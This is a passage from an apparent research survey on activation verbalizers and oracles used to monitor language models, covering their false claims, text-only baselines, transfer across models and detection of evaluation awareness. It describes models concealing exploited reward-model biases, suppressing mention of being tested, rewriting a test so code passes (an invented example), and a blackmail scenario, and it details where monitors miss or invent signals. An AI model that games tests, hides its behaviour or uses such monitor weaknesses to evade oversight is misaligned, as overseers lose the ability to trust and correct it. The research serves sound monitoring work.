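| Gemma-3-27B | 42.9% | 0.89 | 0.53 | 55.0% |

Agreement among the oracle's sampled answers differed from its accuracy by 6 to 18 percentage points on average, compared with 56 to 78 for its stated confidence. Changing how random the sampling is can narrow the gap, and five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good setting. With more labelled examples, rescaling the probability that the oracle assigned to its answer worked about as well as measuring agreement, and it needed one generation instead of twenty.

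The last column shows that the oracles could use more of the information in the activations than their free-text answers revealed. Most wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words and were often generic, such as "secret" or "password". When the researchers had the oracles score the 20 words in these cases, they found the right one between a third and half of the time. Scoring requires a list of candidates, though, which an auditor looking for an unforeseen problem does not have.

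Agreement can also serve as a filter. On a secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers for each case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but the filter discarded about four-fifths of the cases.

These results are for one-word answers, where agreement is easy to count. It is harder to judge for long descriptions, which can share a theme but contradict each other on every detail. Agreement also measures how consistent an oracle is, and a mistake from its training may appear in all 20 samples. The four oracles in the calibration study shared one training recipe, and oracles trained another way may behave differently.

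### Training for fewer false claims

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, September 2026) separates reading an activation from answering questions. One model, called an inverter, is trained to reconstruct the original text from the activation at the text's last token. A second model then answers questions using only the reconstruction. A reader can inspect the reconstruction to see whether a wrong answer came from an error in it or from the second model misreading it.

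The inverter first learns by copying known texts. The researchers then have it write eight reconstructions for each activation and score each one on whether it supports a correct answer about the main idea, whether it supports a correct answer about a detail, and how well its names and numbers match the original. Further training makes high-scoring reconstructions more likely. Because the score compares the reconstruction with the original text, it can penalise an invented name directly, which the NLA loss cannot do.

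The test used 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' notes and activations from Llama 3.1 8B. An activation oracle gave an invented patient name 99% of the time, compared with 87% and 90% for two other trained verbalizers and 10% for the new method. The new method gave the correct name only 3% of the time, so it mostly avoided errors by leaving the name out.

The drop in invented names seems more likely to come from separating the two steps than from preference training. With separate steps, the answering model can decline when the reconstructed text contains no name. The rate of invented names was already 6% before preference training and rose slightly afterwards. Preference training did help with main ideas. The final version identified the intent of harmful requests 77% of the time, compared with 54% to 66% for the other verbalizers.

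It also made some details less accurate. The final version gave the patient's sex correctly 70% of the time, no better than answering without any information about the patient, while the older verbalizers were almost always right. All these scores measure agreement with the input text. An inverter that learns to reproduce the text won't necessarily report a plan that the text doesn't mention.

### What an omission means

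A verbalizer can also fail to report something present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports that training an oracle on a model with a hidden concept could make the oracle worse at reporting that concept, even though a simple classifier could still detect it inside the oracle. This is another reason not to treat a description that mentions no hidden intention as evidence that the model has none. Training a verbalizer on the model under investigation may not prevent such omissions and could make them more likely.

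### How to read a description

These findings suggest judging each claim in a description separately rather than accepting or rejecting the whole description. In an invented example, a monitor flags a coding assistant that has reported a successful repair, and a reviewer generates descriptions at ten tokens of the assistant's report.

| Claim | Descriptions containing it | What the reviewer should do |
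|---|---|---|
| The task involves software tests | 10 of 10 | Accept it, since the transcript confirms it |
| The user quoted an error about a missing password | 1 of 10 | Search the transcript and discard the claim if the error isn't there |
| The assistant rewrote a test so that the program would pass | 7 of 10 | Compare the test before and after the repair |
| The assistant intends to hide this from the user | 6 of 10 | Treat it as a hypothesis and look for independent evidence |

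The reviewer should first check the claims that can be verified against the transcript or files. This removes obvious inventions and gives a rough idea of how reliable the verbalizer is on this kind of text. It doesn't give an error rate for the claim about hiding the change, even if that claim recurs often.

To test the claim about hiding, the reviewer could generate descriptions for similar repairs that were honest. If those also mention an intention to hide something, the verbalizer probably tends to produce that phrase whether or not the assistant is hiding anything. If they don't, the reviewer could rerun the task with an instruction to list every changed file and see whether the assistant still leaves the test out of its report.

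A reviewer questioning an oracle should also ask an open question before suggesting an answer, try several wordings, and sample each one repeatedly. Asking the same questions without any activations, as Jakkli and colleagues recommend, shows which answers come from the question alone. If the reviewer can list the possible explanations, having the oracle score each one will probably work better than asking for free text, as long as the list includes innocent explanations and doesn't omit the true one.

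## Do descriptions say anything the visible text does not?

A description can be accurate and still be useless to a monitor that already has the transcript. Suppose a user writes, "My husband's job took us from Lyon to Osaka, and I can't find a dentist who speaks French." An auditor gives an activation oracle the target model's activations from this message and asks whether the model believes the user is married. If the oracle answers yes, it may have found that belief in the activations, or it may have recovered the words "my husband" and inferred the marriage itself, as anyone reading the message would.

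This shortcut is text inversion. The answer is correct either way, so counting correct answers doesn't show where they came from.

The usual control is a text-only baseline, a language model that gets the transcript and the question but no activations. A monitor that has the transcript gains from a verbalizer only if the verbalizer beats this baseline. The choice of baseline matters because a weak model will miss things that a stronger one would find in the same text.

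### Questions that the text already answers

Li and colleagues applied this control to a test that earlier work had used to evaluate verbalizers. The target model processes text that names a subject, and the verbalizer has to supply a related fact. The six kinds of fact include a country's currency, the sport an athlete plays and the country a dish comes from. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target model and verbalizer, Pan and colleagues' method answered 64% of the questions correctly on average. An ordinary copy of Llama also scored 64% by reading the text. With Ministral 8B, the ordinary copy scored 68% and the verbalizer 61%.

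The researchers then checked whether activations hold enough of the text for inversion to work. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from activations, then gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. Using every token's activation at layer 15, this method averaged 64% across the six kinds of fact, compared with 61% for the trained verbalizer at the same layer. Reconstructions from a single activation were much rougher, and answers based on them matched an untrained verbalizer on only about half the tasks. Text inversion is therefore easier for an oracle that receives the activations for a whole passage than for an NLA, which reads one activation at a time.

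### Whose knowledge a description contains

In that test, the verbalizer and the target model have the same factual knowledge. To give the target model facts that the verbalizer lacked, Li and colleagues invented people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned only the target model on their biographies. If the verbalizer then named the right country, it would seem to have extracted it from the target model.

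In one version of the test, each person's attributes matched the associations of their name. Pan and colleagues' verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time, but a text-only Llama with no information about these people was right 36% of the time, so the country could often be guessed from the name alone. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, the verbalizer's score fell to 3%, and its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned. In another version, with made-up countries and foods, the verbalizer scored zero on every attribute.

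Training the verbalizer on the made-up facts as well raised its average score to about 24%, but it averaged about 27% when only the verbalizer had learned the facts. The target model had no knowledge of the facts in that case, so the correct answers must have come from the verbalizer's own training or from luck. Luck probably played some part, because each attribute had at most ten possible values.

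### Predicting what would change an answer

People monitoring a model more often want to know why it behaved as it did. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether oracles, NLAs and SAE feature labels help explain behaviour that nobody had planted. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, searched chatbot conversations, most of them real, for unexpected responses. It then edited each prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour recurred in 30 new responses.

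In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma-3-27B gave the range of a function's return values as 2 to 9, when it was actually 2 to 11. The function's parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

For each edit, the claim was that it would change how often the behaviour occurred. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was no more than 15. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the probability that each claim was true, either from the transcript alone or with up to five calls to one of the tools. A single call could return NLA descriptions at 32 tokens, or the SAE labels of the 15 most active features at each of 32 tokens.

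None of the tools improved the predictions for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after the researchers had Claude Fable 5 optimise each tool's prompts and settings overnight. Unfamiliarity with the tools probably doesn't explain this, since Karvonen led the original work on activation oracles and all three of his co-authors also worked on NLAs.

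The tools' output improved some predictions by revealing an association that the target model had memorised, but it worsened others by omitting the relevant fact or being misleading, and these losses offset the gains. The output almost always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but it rarely connected them. Among claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's output stated that one caused the other only 0.6% of the time. For the Gemma mistake, a description that mentioned parameter names and number ranges would add little, because both are already in the transcript.

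Every behaviour in this test had a cause in the prompt that an edit could remove, and a strong reader may be good at guessing such causes. Some effects may also be impossible to predict without running the edit, so nobody knows how much better the predictions could have been. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the result a bad sign for harder questions that nobody can check by editing the prompt, such as whether an unstated suspicion of being tested drove a behaviour.

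Karvonen and colleagues also reconsidered four published investigations that had used NLAs to generate hypotheses. In one, a rigged calculator tool gave Claude Opus 4.6 the answer 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found NLA descriptions suggesting that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem. A separate method, which traces how features affect one another and the output, supported this. But Karvonen and colleagues found that Opus could guess the cause in all four investigations when given only a description of the behaviour. The NLA may still have helped the investigators notice the right explanation sooner.

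### Original activations against a replay

A monitor that benefits from activations may not need those from the original conversation. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (October 2026), Oldfield and colleagues tested how much worse a monitor performs when the target model processes an altered copy of the conversation instead of the original.

In the researchers' main task, the target model reads a Reddit post and decides whether the poster was in the wrong. The user adds an opinion, and the model's answer agrees with it. The monitor has to judge whether the answer would have been different without the opinion. The researchers know the correct label because they also ran the model without the opinion.

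The monitors are small sets of extra weights attached to the target model. They switch on only after the model has answered, and read the activations stored from the conversation. They answer yes or no, without a description. In a preliminary test, the researchers added a random vector to the activations with either a plus or a minus sign. Monitors learned to identify the sign, although nothing in the text depended on it, so they can read information that is only in the activations.

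The researchers trained one monitor on the original activations and three others on activations from replays, each altered in a different way:

- The paraphrased replay rewords the post but keeps its meaning.
- The serialized replay keeps the exact words but puts the whole exchange into one user message, with tags marking who wrote what.
- The re-prompted replay keeps the words and the turns but begins with a note that this is a copy of an earlier conversation.

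All the monitors had to predict what happened in the original conversation. The table gives their AUROCs, averaged over five training runs, and the gain from using the original activations instead of the best replay.

| Target model | Paraphrased | Serialized | Re-prompted | Original | Gain over best replay (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.010 (0.003 to 0.018) |
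| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.014 (0.009 to 0.019) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.004 (−0.002 to 0.010) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.009 (0.005 to 0.014) |

The largest gain, 0.014, means the monitor ranks about 14 more of every 1,000 pairs correctly. For Gemma-4-12B, the interval includes zero. Paraphrasing reduced performance by much more, perhaps because the target model can react differently to a reworded post.

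In the second task, an agent reviewed a proposed code change that contained an injected instruction to accept it. The gains over the best replay were similar, at 0.011 for Qwen3-14B and 0.009 for Gemma-4-12B. The researchers couldn't use the two larger models because they each accepted almost every change or rejected almost every one.

The difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers in the original run also did well on the Reddit task. If the model only slightly preferred the answer that the user had suggested, it would probably have answered differently without the suggestion. This measure needed no training and had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. It was less reliable on the code task, where it reached 0.82 for Gemma-4-12B but only 0.56 for Qwen3-14B.

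Original activations seem to help more when paraphrasing the post changed the label, which means that the model's answer without the user's opinion depended on the wording. Each test set for the Reddit task had between 126 and 172 of these cases on average. All the monitors did worse on them, and the AUROC of the log-probability difference was up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. The monitor trained on the original activations did best on these cases for all four models, often by a wider margin than in the full test. A plausible reason is that the meaning of the text doesn't determine the answer in these cases, so details of the original computation matter more.

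Every trained monitor in this comparison reads activations from the same model. The results therefore show that the original activations have only a small advantage over replayed ones, but they don't show how well a strong text-only reader would do. They also don't measure the value of descriptions, because Oldfield and colleagues trained each monitor on thousands of labelled examples of one question and gave it the whole conversation, while an NLA has to describe one activation without being given the question.

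### Secrets that are not in the prompt

Verbalizers do better when fine-tuning has given the target model a secret. In the secret-word test described earlier, oracles named the word in a fifth to a half of cases, even though the word never appeared in the text.

Karvonen and colleagues describe a simple strategy that works on this test. The auditor looks for concepts that are active at the start of the assistant's turn but unrelated to the conversation, such as "lighthouse" when the user has asked for a pasta recipe. They think this explains why the same tools failed to help with behaviour that nobody had planted. The cause of such behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so nothing in the description looks out of place. Success at finding implanted secrets may therefore be weak evidence that the tools would help with a deployed model whose faults arose in ordinary training.

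Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a more complicated secret. They investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal this. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover the common cause of the odd behaviours.

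The agent could succeed without access to the training data, using only an NLA and conversations with the model. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got Haiku to put chocolate in a recipe. A reader of the transcript would see only a strange recipe, but the agent found NLA descriptions in which the chocolate was described as a known reward-model bias. Labels from an SAE trained on similar general text identified individual biases, such as the one about chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

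The NLA may not have read this idea from the activations, because its verbalizer began as a copy of the altered Haiku and already had the invented study in its weights. Li and colleagues' experiments show that a description can present information from the verbalizer's own weights as if it came from the target model. The source hardly matters for this audit, because any information about the study in the copy's weights came from the model under investigation. It would matter if the auditor wanted to know whether Haiku was using that information when it wrote a particular recipe.

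The result also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers knew from earlier work that the idea was active just before the midpoint, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know this. When the agent could search the pretraining documents, it often found the invented study almost immediately, and the NLA gave it no further advantage.

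### Suspecting a test without saying so

The best evidence that descriptions reveal something a model leaves unstated in its ordinary behaviour concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, and its writing may not show whether it has noticed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it was being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

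Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured Opus 4.6's unstated awareness of being tested by describing its activations at 50 random tokens from its responses in each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grader found that any of the descriptions referred to a test. The grader had to distinguish such references from remarks about a question's format. It agreed with human graders on 97% of a sample of 186 descriptions.

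For comparison, the researchers applied the same method to 50 transcripts of coding work inside Anthropic. They classified two (4%) as showing awareness of being tested, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on ten of 16 safety and capability evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was being tested.

The researchers couldn't observe what the model believed, so they tried to change the belief. They made a vector representing the difference between a prompt that announced a test and a similar prompt that didn't. Adding this vector to the model's activations raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to seem more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound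 in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The measured rate stayed the same or fell on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise.

In these experiments, the measured rate rises when the model should be more suspicious and falls when it should be less suspicious. That doesn't establish that a rate of 20% means the model suspected a test 20% of the time, because the rate depends heavily on how many tokens the researchers sample. Suppose one description in 220 refers to a test, independently of the others. Sampling 10 tokens from each transcript would then give a rate of about 4%, sampling 50 would give 20%, and sampling 200 would give 60%, with no change in the model's suspicion.

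In one evaluation, Opus 4.6's visible text mentioned suspicion of a test more often than the descriptions did. In this scenario, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. One reason for the difference is that only a sample of tokens was described, and the responses ran to thousands of tokens. If a remark about being tested takes up 40 tokens in a response of 4,000, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. But descriptions at tokens right beside the remark didn't mention a test either, so sampling isn't the whole explanation.

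Text inversion could explain some of the positive results. The verbalizer is a copy of Opus 4.6, so it may recognise a question from a well-known benchmark as a test as easily as the target model does. The realistic rewrites don't rule this out, because they also change the text. The added-vector experiment is stronger evidence because it leaves the prompts unchanged, but it mainly shows that the verbalizer can detect a suspicion the researchers inserted. The researchers compared the descriptions with the target model's statements about being tested. A harder comparison would be with a language model's guesses, based on the transcript, about whether the target model suspected a test.

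### A model that marks its own suspicion

Donnelly and colleagues built a model that let them check in each conversation whether it believed it was being evaluated. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training removed most remarks about tests from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers. They call the result a model organism, meaning a model given a particular trait so that researchers can study that trait.

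The symbol generally behaves as intended. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to one multiple-choice exam and in 14.8% of answers to ordinary chatbot requests. When the system prompt stated that the conversation was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset in that comparison.

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations that preceded it. They built every method on the original Qwen model so that none could learn what the symbol meant. They used ten probes, an activation oracle, and the Jacobian Lens, which turns an activation into scores for words in the model's vocabulary. They asked the oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment.

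None of the methods was reliable. Across four datasets, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.66, the best version of the Jacobian Lens 0.72 and the best version of the oracle 0.63. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best of many versions using the same results. An untrained copy of the model, with its best version picked the same way, had a median of 0.58, so the oracle's training added little. On ordinary chatbot requests, the oracle reached only 0.56.

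The study didn't test NLAs. The symbol also covers only some kinds of awareness. It tends to appear where the original Qwen model would have remarked that a prompt looked like a test question, but it doesn't correlate with cases where Qwen would have suspected that someone was testing its intentions, as in the blackmail scenario. The extra training may also have changed the activations in ways that make methods built on the original model work less well.

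These results are compatible with those of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, whose NLA measurements compare average rates between groups of transcripts. A weak signal can show up clearly in an average. Donnelly and colleagues asked whether the methods could identify which individual conversations the model had recognised as tests. A monitor that flags individual cases must do the same, and so far nobody has shown that descriptions make this possible for evaluation awareness.

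### What a description could add

A model's activations depend only on its weights and the text, apart from small numerical differences. Oldfield and colleagues relied on this when they rebuilt the original activations by running the recorded tokens through the model again. So anything a description adds to the complete transcript must be about what the model learned in training or what it did with the text.

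Descriptions most clearly add to the visible text when they reveal something the model learned in training, such as a secret word or an invented Oxford study, that the transcript never mentions. The evidence for this is good, but almost all of it comes from models that researchers had deliberately altered.

A description could also show how the model interpreted something ambiguous. Someone reading the transcript may see that a strange request could be a joke, a test or a real emergency, but not know which way the model interpreted it. The evidence on evaluation awareness suggests that descriptions carry some of this information on average. To be useful in a single case, a description would have to be more accurate than the reader's own guess.

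Descriptions might also reveal calculations and plans that the model hasn't written down. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning and start again. The oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it was given only the last activation, and 2.10 when it was given the last 50. The higher score beat Qwen3-8B's own answers when it read the full text. Oracles rarely beat text-only controls, but this oracle's score was still low, and a stronger model reading the text might have closed the gap. Bauer and colleagues expect oracles to be most useful for models that do much of their reasoning without writing it down, because their transcripts reveal less.

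There is less reason to expect descriptions to identify which part of a prompt caused a behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tested this and found that the tools gave a strong reader no advantage. An operator who can rerun the model can test a suspected cause directly by editing the prompt.

A description can also add information when the monitor sees only part of the transcript. In Hauke and colleagues' medical system, the judge never sees the patient's record, so even a description that only repeats an instruction hidden in the record gives the judge new information. Text inversion is useful in that setup, but a monitor with access to the record could find the same instruction without a verbalizer.

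## Do descriptions carry over to other models?

An operator who moves to a new model could repeat the training method on it, as researchers have done successfully on many models. The operator could instead use an existing verbalizer, but reading an unrelated model's activations takes extra training. If the new model is a lightly fine-tuned version of the old one, the existing verbalizer usually still works. The operator could also reuse feature labels written for an older model, but there is little evidence on whether they remain accurate.

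### Repeating the method

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released NLAs for four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) later used all four to study fine-tuned models. Chalnev independently got a similar method to work on Qwen3-8B. Hauke and colleagues repeated part of their medical study on a Llama model with its own NLA.

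The quality of descriptions varies between models. The four oracles in Torrielli and colleagues' secret-word test were all trained the same way, but the best was right about twice as often as the worst. An operator who pays to train a verbalizer for a new model therefore also has to measure that verbalizer's error rate.

### Why a vector from one model means nothing in another

Activations from different models often have different lengths, such as 2,560 numbers in Qwen3-4B and 4,096 in OLMo-2-7B. Even when the lengths match, the 300th number in one model has no particular relation to the 300th in another. Elhage and colleagues' point about rotation implies that two models could behave identically and still have different coordinates.

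In the earlier toy example, an activation's first entry was positive only for texts about forgery, and its second only for texts that mentioned a deadline. We'll call that model A. Suppose model B holds the same information, but with the coordinates rotated a quarter turn, so that (x, y) in A becomes (−y, x) in B.

| Text | Activation in A | Activation in B |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery and a deadline | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
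| Forgery, no deadline | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) |

A verbalizer trained on A would misread B's activation for the first text. The −0.8 would look like a strong sign that the text isn't about forgery, so the verbalizer would wrongly describe the text as harmless, with a deadline. The description would be fluent, and its wording wouldn't show that the vector came from the wrong model.

The two rows are enough to work out a map from B to A. In both, A's first entry equals B's second, and A's second entry equals B's first with the sign reversed. The map is therefore

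(u, v) → (v, −u)

For a third text, with a deadline but no forgery, B's activation is (−0.8, −0.6). The map turns this into (−0.6, 0.8), which matches A's activation for the same text. With real models, researchers run many texts through both models and fit a map with millions of entries.

Measurements on real models are consistent with this. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of Llama-3.1-8B with those of other models on the same inputs. The average similarity was 97% for its predecessor Llama-3-8B and 85% for the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. It was 0.1% for Qwen3-8B, whose activations have the same length.

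A good map between two models doesn't always exist, because they may not represent the same things. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, screened models by fitting a linear map from each one to Llama-3.2-3B, then testing how often they could match a translated activation to its own text among 4,096 candidates. The matches were correct at least 90% of the time for the models they kept and at most 5% of the time for those they rejected. Their later results therefore cover only models that map well to Llama-3.2-3B.

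An operator can avoid the mapping problem by giving the other model's transcript to a model that already has a verbalizer. But the verbalizer then describes the activations of the model reading the transcript, not those of the model that wrote it.

### One verbalizer for several models

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which shares several authors with the later *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, presents a verbalizer that can read different target models. An adapter, a trained network between the target model and the verbalizer, turns one activation into a series of vectors. The verbalizer takes these in place of the starting vectors of ordinary tokens.

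Training has two stages. In the first, the verbalizer stays frozen while the adapter learns, from about 469,000 samples, to produce vectors from which the verbalizer can reproduce the original text of up to 64 tokens. In the second, the adapter and a small set of weights added to the verbalizer are trained on about 950,000 questions about the text, such as what someone's profession was.

To test transfer, the researchers kept the added weights from one target model and trained only a new adapter for another. The table gives the results as BERTScores, which measure how similar an answer's meaning is to the reference answer's.

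| Target model | Verbalizer | What the researchers trained on this target | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Adapter and added weights | 0.344 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, with added weights from Llama | Adapter only | 0.347 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Adapter and added weights | 0.379 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Adapter and added weights | 0.369 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B, with added weights from Qwen | Adapter only | 0.346 |

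Transfer to another model lowered scores little or not at all in these tests. For comparison, Pan and colleagues' method scored 0.327 when Qwen was used to read its own internals and 0.370 when Llama was used to read its own. Untrained methods scored below zero on both models.

The researchers also compared validation losses, which are lower when the verbalizer gives more probability to the tokens of the correct answer. With Qwen3-4B as the verbalizer, the loss was 1.64 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.68 for Gemma-3-4B, 1.66 for Gemma-3-12B and 1.58 for Yi-1.5-34B. A loss of 1.64 is equivalent to choosing among about five equally likely tokens at each step. The size of the verbalizer mattered more than the choice of target. For the Llama target, the loss was 1.92 with a 0.6-billion-parameter verbalizer and 1.51 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

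A small verbalizer can also save compute. One pass through the training data took 14.3 processor-hours with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen, compared with 33.6 when a 12-billion-parameter model read its own activations. The losses differed by only 0.059, although losses from models with different vocabularies aren't strictly comparable. Part of the saving came from storing the activations in advance, so the target model didn't have to stay in memory.

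The verbalizer depends on the activations. When the researchers removed the adapter's output but kept the added weights, answers about specific facts and the gist of a text became much worse. But the verbalizer could have answered every question through text inversion alone, so the results don't show that a shared verbalizer can report a plan or a belief. The method is also less universal than its name suggests, because it needs a new adapter for each target model and for each layer within a model.

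Preference training can remove the disadvantage of using another model. Zhao and colleagues tested their text-reconstructing inverter on 1,560 short texts, again asking about the main idea and a detail of each. Before preference training, the inverter built from the target model itself did better. For Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.458 out of 1, compared with 0.389 for one built from Qwen3-4B. After four rounds of preference training, the Llama inverter scored 0.608 and the Qwen inverter 0.624. The Qwen3-4B inverter also did better than the one built from Mistral-Small-24B at reading Mistral's activations, by 0.638 to 0.587.

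Some of these gains may reflect what Qwen3-32B tends to score highly, since it both supplied the training rewards and graded the final answers. The text also became repetitive. In over a third of the reconstructions that Qwen3-4B wrote for Llama after four rounds, at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats.

### Translating activations for an existing NLA

Kim and colleagues left a released NLA unchanged and translated other models' activations into a form it could take as input. They first built a shared space from four small models. Each model has one linear map into the space and one back out, and all four models use the same small networks in between. The maps and networks are trained to place the models' activations for the same text close together in the shared space while keeping each model's activation recoverable from it. To add another model, they train only its two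 maps. About 10,000 matched positions in ordinary text were enough for OLMo-2-7B.

The researchers connected Qwen2.5-7B to this space and used its NLA to describe translated activations from five other models. To check the results, they trained a classifier on the NLA's usual descriptions to tell which of nine groups a text came from, such as mathematics, toxic comments or film reviews. The classifier was right 95.3% of the time on descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's own activations, 88.2% to 94.4% for the four original models, and 84.9% for OLMo. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

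A test with nine broad groups is easy, and a published example shows that the details can change between models. For the same text, the description of Qwen2.5-7B's own activation mentioned findings from cancer-prevention trials. The description from Llama's activation was about aging and cancer, the one from SmolLM2 was about prostate-cancer imaging, and the one from OLMo was about a debate over cancer and diet. All four descriptions fit medical journalism, but they would give a reviewer four different accounts of what the article claimed.

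Translation may also lose the information a monitor most needs, such as a suspicion or hidden aim that only a newly added model has. The maps learn from what several models have in common when they read the same text, and training pulls the new model towards the average of the others. The information could be lost even if the shared space preserves most of the new model's activation. Kim and colleagues did not test for this loss.

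A related experiment suggests that content can also come from the receiving model. Researchers took an activation from the middle of Llama, translated it, and ran it through Qwen's upper layers to finish the computation. When asked which AI model it was, the combined system answered that it was Qwen. Across all model pairs, the combined system's next token matched the receiving model's usual choice 72% to 88% of the time.

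Probes trained on the shared space also transfer. They had an average AUROC of 0.959 on OLMo without retraining, compared with 0.966 on the four models that supplied the training data. An operator who can translate activations well enough to reuse a verbalizer can probably reuse probes too, which weakens one of the arguments for general verbalizers.

### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

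Li, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned several models to describe the SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B, using existing feature labels as the correct answers. They tested the models on 1,550 features held out from training, and a judge scored how close each description was to the existing label. They also tested the models on whole activations, which the models had not trained on. The score for this second test is 100 times the correlation between the strengths predicted from the description and the actual strengths.

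| Model writing the description | Similarity to the target's activations | Score on features | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | – | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map fitted in advance | 21% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map starting at random | – | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |
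| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | – | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The target model scored only six points higher than Qwen on features, but more than twice as high on whole activations. Even an untrained copy of the target did better than the trained Qwen on whole activations when the best of its five attempts was counted.

The advantage seems to come more from having similar activations than from being the same model. Llama-3-8B did as well as the target itself, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse. Fitting the 70B model's map in advance, so that its coordinates started closer to the target's, nearly tripled its score on whole activations. But similarity doesn't explain every result. When Gemma-2-9B was the target, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 at describing the features, compared with 43.5 for Gemma-2-9B itself and 34.5 for Llama-3.1-8B.

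Self-explanation also needs less data. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, or 0.8% of the total, Llama reached 71% of its final score on features (roughly 54 points), while Qwen reached 35% of its own (roughly 25 points). Across the 31 layers with labels, this is about 32,000 labels, which would cost about $300 at the price Andrylie and colleagues paid for theirs.

These gaps look larger than the ones in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, where another model was almost as good as the target. The training probably explains much of the difference. Li, Guo and colleagues trained on feature directions and used a single linear map per layer. The universal verbalizer had a much larger adapter and was trained on whole activations, the same kind of vector it was tested on.

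Two further tests measured how well the models could predict behaviour. In one, the researchers replaced part of the target model's activations with those from a different sentence, and the explainer model predicted the new output. Qwen3-8B predicted its own output exactly 64.0% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen's output exactly 54.1% of the time. But a Qwen explainer trained without the inserted activation still scored 59.9%, so most of Qwen's lead over Llama didn't come from reading that activation.

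In the other test, the explainer read a multiple-choice question that included a hint and predicted how the target would answer without the hint. The explainer received only text. Qwen predicted its own answers correctly 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% when Llama predicted Qwen's answers. A copy of Qwen may do well simply because it would answer the question the same way.

Using a different model to describe the target's activations has one advantage for monitoring. If its description included a secret that it couldn't have learned or guessed, that would be stronger evidence that the secret was in the activation than the same description from a copy of the target, which might supply the secret from its own weights.

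### Fine-tuned versions of the same model

A fine-tuned model starts with the same coordinates as the original, so its activations may remain readable. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this with the four released NLAs and 20 fine-tuned versions of each target, each trained to conceal a different secret word. They measured the change in the fraction of variance explained (FVE) on ten neutral prompts and on ten that tried to make the model reveal its word. They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations, on a scale where 1 is the typical spread between neutral prompts in the original model.

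| Model | Median shift, neutral | Median shift, secret-word prompts | Change in FVE, neutral | Change in FVE, secret-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
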